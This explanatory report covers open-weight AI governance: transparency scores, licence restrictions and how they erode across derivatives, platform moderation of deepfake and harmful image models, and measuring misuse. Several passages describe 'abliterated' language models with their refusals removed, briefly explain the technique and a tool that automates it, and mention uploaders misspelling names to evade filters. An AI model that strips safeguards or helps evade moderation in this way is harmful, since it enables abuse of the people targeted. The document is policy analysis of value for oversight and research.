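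Users don't seem to put much pressure on developers to do better on social effects. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 active models. For general language models, 28 percent of the topics people raised concerned access and licensing, 7 percent concerned documentation and tutorials, and less than 1 percent concerned bias and moderation. But the people who post there are mostly trying to get a model running, and they are unlikely to include, for example, a job applicant whom a biased model has rejected.

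### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A model card covers one model, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whole companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their data to the effects of their models after release. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have produced the index since 2023. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, five of which develop open-weight models (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

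| Developer | Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Average of all 13 companies | | 41 |

The five open developers averaged 50, and the eight closed developers about 35. IBM accounts for most of that lead, since the other four open developers averaged only 39. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates IBM and AI21 Labs, which are quite transparent, from the three more influential open developers, which are relatively opaque. Yet AI21 Labs, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, is among the ten companies that disclosed none of the key environmental information, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

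The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Scores fell partly because the researchers added indicators and made several old ones stricter. Companies that write their own reports for the index, as IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta did, also tend to score considerably higher than those whose information the researchers have to collect, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta's low score is harder to explain in this way because it took part. The index measures disclosure, not conduct, so a company could earn points by describing poor labour practices in detail. It also leaves out Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Thinking Machines, which have since published some of the most capable open weights.

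### Documenting what happens afterward

Most model cards date from the day of release and rarely record what people did with the model afterwards. In 2025 the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined how developers could fill that gap. Its report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, sets out four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research into its effects on areas such as jobs and the environment, reporting incidents and policy breaches, and publishing summaries of user feedback.

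They found that developers collect some of this information but generally don't share it, and little evidence that anyone tracked and reported the use of open models. This is partly because people can run the weights where the developer can't monitor them. The other reasons also apply to closed models. No standard sets out who should report what, so model developers and the companies that build products on their models hold each other responsible. Product companies have the usage data but may be unable to share it because of privacy or competition, and a developer that publishes evidence of harm risks lawsuits and bad press.

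Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) followed up on 13 organisations. The public has more information than ever on how people use AI and on possible effects on employment, but not on how common harms and serious incidents are. Most of the progress in reporting usage came from companies that run their own services. Guidance on reporting exists for open models, but practical difficulties keep developers from following much of it.

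### What the licences allow

A licence is a rights holder's permission to copy, change and share something, usually with conditions. Licences for open weights differ mainly in whether those conditions limit what people may do with the model.

| Licence | Limits on use | Conditions for passing the model on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices, include the licence and mark changes |
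| OpenRAIL-M | A list of harmful uses | Impose the same limits on the next user |
| Llama 4 | Meta's use policy, plus limits on some companies | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start a derivative's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma (as of 2025) | Google's list of prohibited uses | Give recipients a copy of the agreement |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences that programmers used for software long before anyone applied them to AI. They let anyone use a model for any purpose, including to make money. Apache also explicitly grants the right to use any patents its contributors hold on the work, while MIT has no explicit patent grant. Of the 500 models Chae and colleagues sampled, 223 used Apache and 63 used MIT.

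Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people use, modify and share a model but forbid particular uses. BigScience, the research project that built BLOOM, published one in May 2022 and based some of its restrictions on the limitations described in BLOOM's model cards. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes a tool that combines ten mandatory clauses with others the developer chooses, and notes that OpenRAIL-M and the terms for Llama and Gemma have similar clauses against defamation and harassment.

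RAILs spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that their share on Hugging Face rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent in January 2024, helped by the image model Stable Diffusion. The 2025 study, which covered 1.7 million models, found a share of 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for open-source licences. The two studies may have used slightly different counting methods, but permissive licences have clearly remained more popular.

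Llama 4's licence also protects Meta's business. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) explains that a company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. The licence gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though they could use products that other companies had built on them. GLM-5.3's revenue threshold is a similar commercial condition. None of these terms would reduce misuse by a small criminal group.

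### Who could enforce a limit on use

The developer is the obvious party to enforce a licence, and could sue a user for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Chae and colleagues explain why either case would be difficult. Copyright protects human authorship, and a computer calculated the weights, so courts may decide that nobody holds copyright in them, though there is no settled precedent yet. A contract normally requires the user's agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to and that the user may never have seen. The developer would also have to discover the misuse, which is hard if it happens on a private machine.

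Apertus's gated download is meant to help show that users agreed to the policy. It records each user's acceptance, but it can't do this for people who get a copy from another user.

Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, leaves no room for a use policy and often overrides one. The licence grants broad rights, doesn't require anyone to accept it before using the work, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution, none of which concerns use. They count Qwen, which accounts for 19.2 percent of the models in their sample, among the cases where a developer announced a use policy on its website but didn't mention it in the models' cards or licences.

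Inkling has the same conflict. Its weights are labelled Apache 2.0, but Thinking Machines Lab claims that its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads them or any modified version. On the company's Hugging Face page, a user objected that the label wrongly implies a free and open-source project, and asked the company either to add a notice about the extra terms or to drop the licence. Someone else copied the weights to another repository, also called *Inkling*, under Apache 2.0 alone, and declared that the use policy was not a condition of using that copy. NVIDIA offers the model under its own agreement on its *Inkling* page. People can get essentially the same model under three sets of terms.

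Hosting platforms are in a better position to act than developers, because they can remove a file without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, citing a section of the underlying project's licence. Inference providers can also refuse a customer. Platforms and providers both need to know which terms apply to a model, but they often can't find out when the model is a derivative.

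### How restrictions disappear

The best evidence on this comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used labels, model cards and names to identify which models were built from others, and found about 1.03 million such links. They then used a program to search each licence for ethical limits on use, such as bans on surveillance or harassment. In a sample of 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, 96 percent of the licences the program flagged did contain such limits, and it flagged 91 percent of the licences that contained them.

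The researchers identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations. At each one they measured the share that still visibly carried a restriction. It fell with a half-life of 1.31 generations:

share still showing a restriction ≈ 0.5^(h ÷ 1.31)

Here h is the number of generations since the original. On this curve, about 59 percent of direct derivatives still show a restriction, 35 percent of the next generation and 20 percent of the one after that. Restrictions get lost because someone has to add them to each new model's card or licence, whereas a model's abilities carry over automatically when it is fine-tuned or compressed.

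Xu and colleagues also checked whether a reader could work out a derivative's status from public records. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information was missing or unclear, if an ancestor's was missing, or if it merged models with conflicting terms without explaining the result. By the seventh generation, only 9 percent of models were decidable. They call this the governance horizon, the point where the share drops below 20 percent.

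Only 38 percent of models were decidable after a single step, although the name suggests that problems begin only after six generations. The share was higher at some of the next few steps before falling again. Most derivatives are only a few steps from their original, so the early losses probably matter more than the distant horizon.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as new models are derived from existing ones, although some restrictive licences, including Gemma's, require people to pass the terms on. *Don't Trust the Label* found that when applications were built on models with licences written specifically for machine learning, those licences were kept only 4.2 percent of the time.

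Xu and colleagues stress that losing the licence label doesn't cancel the legal obligation, and their data can't show how many people knowingly broke a licence. They studied one platform at one moment and excluded repositories with restricted access, where developers may take the most care over their terms. They also traced licences through ordinary Python software packages for comparison, and found that restrictiveness dropped at first but then levelled off. Software packages list the packages they depend on in a form that a computer can check. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because it used a different kind of licence and a different measure.

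They then simulated some remedies. If Hugging Face made models with no licence information inherit the terms of their ancestors, the horizon wouldn't move until the rule covered more than half of those models, because many have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the average horizon from 7 generations to about 20 when applied to 75 percent of the models with missing information. However, the simulation labelled a model as restricted when it had no terms to inherit, so some of the gain comes from definite labels that could be wrong.

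### The argument over limits on use

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans a use can't qualify as open source, however harmful the use. The Initiative rejects Llama's licences partly for this reason. The rule reflects a practical concern that if every developer adds its own list of forbidden uses, a programmer who combines ten components has to obey ten lists, some of them vague or contradictory. According to research cited by Chae and colleagues, private companies write these lists alone, and the lists differ widely.

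Much of the burden of restrictive or unclear licences falls on users who try to comply with them, since fraudsters would ignore them. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish built on weights with a non-commercial restriction, while the related code has an MIT licence. A Kurdish developer may use the models in research but can't be sure that the licences allow publishing a bug fix or converting the weights to run on a phone.

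Supporters of use restrictions can argue that most users aren't fraudsters. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will often obey a clause even if nobody is likely to enforce it in court, and a platform can cite a breach of the terms as grounds for removing a harmful derivative. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a standard use policy, so that the licence and the policy at least no longer contradict each other. They acknowledge that enforcement would remain difficult, and they list as an open question how to measure whether these measures reduce misuse.

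Many forbidden uses, such as fraud and child abuse images, are already crimes, and a licence adds little except a reason for platforms to act sooner. It can add more where the law allows something the developer objects to, such as certain kinds of surveillance. But the open-source objection is also strongest here, because a private company is restricting what the law lets other people do. A short, standard list of serious harms is easier to defend than a long policy that each company writes for itself. Because no licence will stop criminals, a developer that expects its model to be dangerous in their hands needs to deal with that danger before release.

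## Rules and enforcement on hosting platforms

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a hosting platform, the largest of which is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), by Nvidia's chief executive, reports that the platform had more than 3 million models and 18 million users in September. Civitai specialises in image models. ModelScope is Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face in China, and GitHub mostly hosts code, including code for running models.

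### What a platform controls

A platform can refuse an upload or scan it, decide whether the model appears in search, attach a warning label, put conditions on the download, and delete the files. On Hugging Face, users can see the results of a malicious-code scan before they download, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator. A clean result means that the file is unlikely to harm the computer that opens it, but the scan doesn't assess what the model will write or draw.

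Gated downloads give Hugging Face less control than they appear to, because the person who uploads a model decides whether to gate it. Visitors to a gated model must log in, share their username and email address, and accept the uploader's terms. The uploader can admit everyone automatically or approve each request by hand. Manual approval can keep some people out if the uploader checks who is asking, but uploaders can also gate models made for people who want no limits. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Anyone who accepted the conditions could access its files, so the gate did little more than collect usernames and email addresses.

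Hugging Face also runs models. Its "Spaces" are small web applications that users build and anyone can try in a browser. They often run on Hugging Face's own machines, where the company, much like an inference provider, could in principle block some requests.

### From complaint to decision

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, an early test of the platform's rules. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board, then used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages there without telling the board's users. Researchers objected, some on the model's page. Others replied that people who study toxic speech need models that produce it. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model. It later left the page up but disabled downloads, which did not remove the copies people already had.

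Hugging Face had to improvise that decision. A year later it revised its content policy and made consent a central principle, as explained in its announcement, *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). It also has a standard complaint process, in which a visitor opens a menu on the model's page, picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion where the uploader can answer and other users can add evidence. But a woman who has found a model of herself may not want to start a public thread about it.

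If Hugging Face agrees with a complaint, it can remove the content, disable access to it, or suspend the account. Uploaders who disagree can write to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the rules with commentary. In copyright cases, which have their own procedure, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader sends a valid counter-notice.

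In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down another copy of GLM-5.3 uploaded by Audnai, the user who had also uploaded the gated copy. Audnai had "abliterated" this one, which means finding and removing the small part of a model's internal computation that determines whether it refuses a request. Its name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Hugging Face prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

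Hugging Face left up the gated copy, which has almost the same name without the last three words. It also left up models from other uploaders that advertise hacking, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose creators claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. It may have acted because of the title, or because somebody complained about that model only. Without a published reason, other uploaders can't learn much from the decision except to choose a less conspicuous name.

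Relying on complaints also leaves most models unexamined. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected Hugging Face's public records up to early September and found that only 7.9 percent of its models had any discussion. Most of these discussions are presumably about other things, such as getting the model to run.

### How the written rules differ

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the policies of seven sites that host image models. Two experts read each policy and sorted what it prohibited or restricted into ten categories with 17 subcategories. Some results for three of the sites are below, along with how many models the researchers later found advertised for each use across eight sites.

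| Advertised use | Hugging Face | Civitai | ModelScope | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,105 |
| Likenesses of real people | Yes | Yes | Yes | 935 |
| Explicit organs, fluids or fetishes | No | Yes | Yes | 9,623 |
| Sexualised poses | No | No | Yes | 17,499 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | Yes | Yes | No | 731 |
| Political misinformation | No | No | Yes | 20 |
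| Infringing intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9,065 |

*"Yes" means that the site prohibits or restricts the use. A model can appear in several rows.*

Of the three platforms, ModelScope has the strictest rules on sexual content and is the only one that restricts political misinformation. Hugging Face permits a good deal of sexual content but forbids it without the consent of the people shown. Platforms marked "yes" for the same restriction can also have quite different rules. Hugging Face has for some time prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai used to allow models of real people but no longer does.

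GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* covers only three kinds of output: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people who did not consent. It bans projects that are designed to produce any of these, or that encourage or suggest doing so. GitHub judges a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation, and links, and by the kind of help its maintainers give. A developer can therefore break the rule without uploading any forbidden images, and a general image tool can comply even though someone could misuse it.

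Regulators have prompted changes to some of these rules. After eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns about school students, Hugging Face began requiring uploaders to take steps against the use of their models for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. eSafety says Hugging Face must now enforce this requirement whenever it learns of a breach. Uploaders must take these steps before uploading, but Hugging Face will usually learn whether they did only after something has gone wrong.

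### Models of real people

The best count of models that depict real people predates Civitai's ban on them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that such models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. Between November 2022 and December 2024, uploaders had published 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

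Four-fifths of the models were LoRA files, which contain small adjustments to an existing model. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, a single consumer graphics card could produce a result in 15 minutes. The tag also covered more people than its name suggests. More than 1,000 of the models carried tags for Instagram personalities, and at least one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers.

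Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. The researchers then hand-labelled a different sample of 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found about 2,080 made to depict a real person. Of those, 96 percent depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December about 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people.

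The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer sexual purposes from the descriptions. Fifteen percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". The lower figure probably reflects the site's rules more than what people did with the models. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since one person can download a file several times, or download it once and make a thousand pictures.

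Hugging Face hosted only 197 of the roughly 2,080 hand-labelled models of real people. All 197 probably broke its policy, because none of their model cards mentioned consent. Civitai banned pictures of real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but applied the ban only to what visitors could see on the site. An uploader could therefore publish a model of an actress that was trained on nude photographs, illustrate it with clothed pictures, and comply with the rules as written.

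Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. The researchers found no model made for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse images. Uploading was also concentrated, with one of the 2,804 people who had published "Celebrity" models responsible for 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggested banning such prolific uploaders and asking for evidence of consent before hosting a model of any real person.

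### Payment companies and Civitai's ban

Civitai changed its rules in the spring of 2025, after payment companies pressured it. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. In May it banned models of real people entirely. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes this ban to payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai said it had to comply to stay accessible to the wider public and keep offering creators ways to earn money. It also said it was working on standards for verifying consent, which might one day let some of these models return.

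Payment companies have power over hosting platforms because a site that can't take cards has trouble selling anything. By then, models of real people had been on Civitai for two and a half years, despite repeated press reports about their use in nonconsensual pornography. The effects of the payment companies and the new laws are hard to separate because both came at about the same time, but the April changes covered fictional material that those laws mostly don't address.

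This is an uncomfortable way to make rules because a payment company doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear appeals, and it has no particular interest in whether a fetish is legal or a model is useful. Its intervention helped the women in the "Celebrity" models, but users lost lawful content in the same months.

Civitai also gave uploaders a short time between announcing the ban and removing their models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose own policy already forbade them.

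### What happened to the banned models

*Monet* tracked this movement between sites on a larger scale. The title is the researchers' name for image models that their developers advertise for harmful services. The researchers searched eight sites with 99 keywords, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and found 42,906 candidates. They had GPT-5 read each candidate's page, keep the models that turned text into images, and decide which harmful uses the page advertised. By the end of May 2026, this process had identified 23,947 models. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that GPT-5's classification of uses was 90 percent accurate.

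About three-quarters of the models were for sex and nudity, 38 percent were for copying protected characters or styles, and 4 percent were for violence. Wang and colleagues counted a use as harmful if any of the seven sites restricted it, and they counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. The total is therefore not a count of distinct models that broke their host's rules. For example, the largest group, 17,499 models for sexualised poses, breaks no rule on Hugging Face or Civitai. The total would also miss any model whose developer avoided the keywords.

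Forty-one percent of the models were copies that one site had made of another site's models. Most of these were on CivArchive, a site set up to preserve models that had disappeared from Civitai and elsewhere. CivArchive publishes no content policy. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, CivArchive added a huge batch of Civitai models. The number of new Monets on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

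Of the 8,318 Monets on CivArchive, 997 had already been removed from Civitai. These made up 12 percent of the archive's Monets and about 4 percent of all Monets in the study. The figures don't show what share of removals failed, because the study doesn't count how many models Civitai removed in total, including those no longer available anywhere.

The study also cannot show how well the ban on models of real people worked, because it counted them differently from earlier research. Wang and colleagues searched with ten keywords and found 935 across all eight sites. Hawkins and colleagues had collected everything under one tag and found 34,439 on Civitai alone.

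CivArchive mostly links to files that other people store, and it uses Hugging Face as its main archive. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories there. The repositories belonged to only 424 accounts, few enough that a company of Hugging Face's size could review them by hand. Moderators who rely on titles, descriptions and complaints would have little to go on, because four-fifths of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, and only 12 percent carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label.

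Deleting a model's page does less to stop the business around it, because the seller loses a place to advertise but keeps the files and the customers. Developers linked from model pages to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where they sold better versions, pictures and custom training. One group of 668 models, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters, shared an order form that listed 649 characters and styles with prices, and a second document showed 914 finished commissions. The pages for another 40 models advertised a service for creating and running fake social media accounts. Two companies also sold access to Monets through APIs, with 3,930 entries between them, so their customers didn't need to download anything.

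### Judging a model by what it might produce

Moderators can judge a photograph by looking at it. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that AI models are harder to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. For example, an image model fine-tuned on photographs of one woman in a sense contains her likeness, but it can also generate new pictures of her, so moderators have to make decisions about pictures that do not exist yet.

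A platform could decide whether to host a model by testing what it can do. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, gave the nine models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing Spaces a plain six-word prompt to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so. A rule against hosting any model capable of this would remove most of the leading image editors, including for people who only want to erase a background.

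*Monet* supports the same conclusion. Specialised models scored 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness on prompts for the harm they advertised, and the general models they came from scored 3.07. The gap is modest, so deleting a specialised model often leaves people with a base model that is nearly as harmful. Likenesses are probably an exception, because a general model's training data usually doesn't include the private person somebody wants to depict.

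The alternative is to judge what the model seems to be for, as GitHub does. This works when developers are candid, but when they aren't, moderators have to look at the material around the model. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress whose file name gave no sign of pornography. It was stored in a directory of clearly pornographic models, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15. A person who looked at the whole directory would have caught the model, though a filter that checked names would have passed it. Wang and colleagues also found 66 models with misspelled names, apparently to get past filters.

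Purpose is hardest to judge for language models without refusals. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for making them, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, called the collection a magnet for bad guys. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Hugging Face's staff needed an open model in July because closed ones refused their questions about an attack. Banning every model without refusals would therefore hinder defenders too, while banning only those whose developers advertise ransomware would hinder them very little.

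A moderator who tests whether a model can generate child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates ways to detect, without generating illegal images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on them. Developers can also disguise the prompts that produce such images, which makes these models harder to detect.

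A platform that runs a model itself can check each request, so it doesn't have to judge the model in advance. Hugging Face seems to have done little of this checking. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the nonprofit AI Forensics, had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. Three percent contained a check on the output, and none contained a check on the user's prompt or submitted picture.

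AI Forensics then set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week it collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73 percent were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise a person in a photograph, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 percent, or about 50 requests, targeted a minor. AI Forensics treats the 73 percent as a lower bound for such Spaces because it hadn't advertised its own as sexual. A few Spaces over one week are too small a sample to support that claim, and persistent users may have rephrased a failed request many times. AI Forensics also couldn't tell how many of the people in the photographs were real. Still, about 50 attempts in a week to make sexual images of children, on tools nobody had promoted, is a serious finding regardless of sampling error.

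US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days after the findings came out. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cites press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. According to MLex, the European Commission said it was also examining the findings.

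Hugging Face may be right that it can't check all 1.5 million Spaces, since users write their code in many different ways, but it may still be able to check the few hundred image editors that most people use. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that the group built and ran on Hugging Face in August, which automatically tests whether a Space will make such images. The platform could use a similar tool to require a filter on any Space that fails, without deleting the underlying model.

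### Sharing removals between platforms

A platform can delete only the copies it hosts. Partnership on AI, in guidance on open models that followed a 2024 workshop with GitHub, therefore describes hosts as one part of a chain that also includes developers, modifiers and application builders, all of whom have to help prevent and respond to misuse. Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share identifiers or hashes of the models they remove, track mirrors, and notify one another of removals.

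A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, so a platform that keeps a list of banned models' hashes can recognise those models on upload without running them or knowing what they do. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone can avoid a match by compressing the model, merging it with another or training it for one more step.

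This weakness matters less for archives, because archivists want exact copies. Wang and colleagues found two Hugging Face repositories that appeared to hold the same 9,982 files. A hash list could have caught most of the Civitai models that users moved to Hugging Face in 2025, unless the users had learned to alter them first. It could help with CivArchive only if the site's operators agreed to use it, or if hosts used it to remove the files CivArchive links to.

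The main objection to sharing removals is that it also shares mistakes. If the 88 percent precision of GPT-5's labels held for whole models, automatic deletion based on them would wrongly remove around 2,800 of the 23,947 models in *Monet*. An uploader whose model is wrongly removed from one site can go elsewhere, but a shared list would remove it from every participating site at once, and the uploader might not know which site to ask for a correction.

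Platforms also remove models for reasons that other platforms don't accept. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face removed models of Xi Jinping but kept singing models of Joe Biden. The removal had a basis in a licence, but a removal list shared between platforms shouldn't be able to suppress satire of the powerful everywhere. ModelScope restricts political misinformation and Hugging Face doesn't, so a list that combined all platforms' removals would hold every platform to the strictest rule on each subject.

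These objections are weakest for models that produce sexual material involving minors or people who have complained. The harm is severe, the three sites in the table all forbid such models, and few people have a legitimate need for them. A list could begin with these models and give the reason for each entry, and the receiving platform could check each entry before deleting anything. For uncensored language models or copyright, where platforms and courts disagree, each site should probably keep deciding for itself. Some harmful models would then stay online, but that seems acceptable if it avoids using one list to determine what everybody may download.

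### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Much of this enforcement depends on Hugging Face, which hosts the original models, many of the copies, and the files behind the best-known archive of banned models. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000.

The announcement gives no date for completing the purchase and doesn't mention regulatory approval. Stokel-Walker referred to Nvidia's "purchase" of the platform in November, but linked only to the same announcement, so that reference isn't evidence that the deal has closed.

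Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, support rival chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. These are statements on a company blog, and Nvidia could change its mind. They also leave out some ways a host can favour its owner. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. It would profit if its models ranked higher in search, or if a new model ran smoothly on its chips weeks before it ran on a competitor's. Huang didn't mention search ranking or who would decide on removals.

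On the other hand, Nvidia has a strong interest in keeping the platform broad, because nearly every open model that people use helps sell chips. Hugging Face has so far done little moderation, and Nvidia can pay for more. Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could improve. As a richer owner with more to lose, Nvidia may remove harmful models faster. It may also give in faster when a government objects to a lawful model, since it needs the goodwill of several governments to sell its chips abroad.

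Outsiders could judge this better if Hugging Face regularly published how many models it had removed, why, and at whose request. It could also publish how it ranks search results, and let researchers compare how it treats Nvidia's models and those of its competitors. These figures would be most useful if publication began before the sale is complete, because outsiders could then compare the platform's record before and after the change of owner.

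## Measuring use and misuse after release

People can run downloaded weights without an internet connection, so the developer receives no record of what they do. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, describes private use as having "no account, no logging, no content filtering" and no provider who can withdraw access.

Researchers therefore have to estimate use and misuse from indirect evidence, and every kind has a bias.

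| Evidence | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Interest in a model on one platform | Bots and automatic systems inflate them, and copies elsewhere go uncounted |
| Family trees of derivatives | Which models people modify and publish | They omit private derivatives and links that nobody reported |
| Traffic at inference providers | How much customers use a model | It omits private machines |
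| Incident reports | That a particular misuse happened | They favour careless attackers and newsworthy cases |
| Surveys | Why people chose a model and whether it helped | Criminals don't answer, and other people may not know which model a product contains |
| Misuse of closed models | What attackers want from AI | It covers only people who accepted the risk of monitoring |

Download counts are the easiest of these figures to get, but they are also easy to fake. In 2026 someone uploaded malicious code to Hugging Face disguised as an OpenAI privacy tool. Within 18 hours it topped the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Bots had probably produced many of both. Automated systems inflate download counts even when nobody is faking them. For example, a test server that fetches the same files every night adds 365 downloads a year.

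Traffic at inference providers reflects actual use more closely, because most providers charge by the token and therefore have to count tokens. But it excludes use by those unwilling to send their prompts to another company, such as hospitals and criminals.

### Family trees of derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reconstructed family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models, using the labels in which uploaders name a model's parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 published derivatives in a tree spanning five generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model, 13 by compression and five by fine-tuning. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned models. A count of direct derivatives alone would have included about an eighth of the total.

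The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A developer that counts derivatives a few weeks after a release may therefore be counting before most of them exist.

The study also compared the models' labels, such as their languages, tasks and licences. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent had labels more similar to each other's than to the parent's. People therefore seem to change models in similar ways, and a developer could use earlier model families to predict some of the changes people will make to its next model.

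The trees include only the links that uploaders reported, so they omit models that companies fine-tune for their own staff and derivatives whose makers hide the original model. The study treats different sizes of one model as separate families, which makes some families look smaller than they are. It also can't distinguish a hobbyist's abandoned experiment from a derivative that thousands of people use every day.

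### Counting models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. The AI security company searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified 3,471 of them as original models without safeguards and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 copies per original. Most of the rest were false matches.

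These models are well under 1 percent of everything on Hugging Face, but people are publishing them faster. People published about 89 originals a month before an automated tool for removing refusals came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

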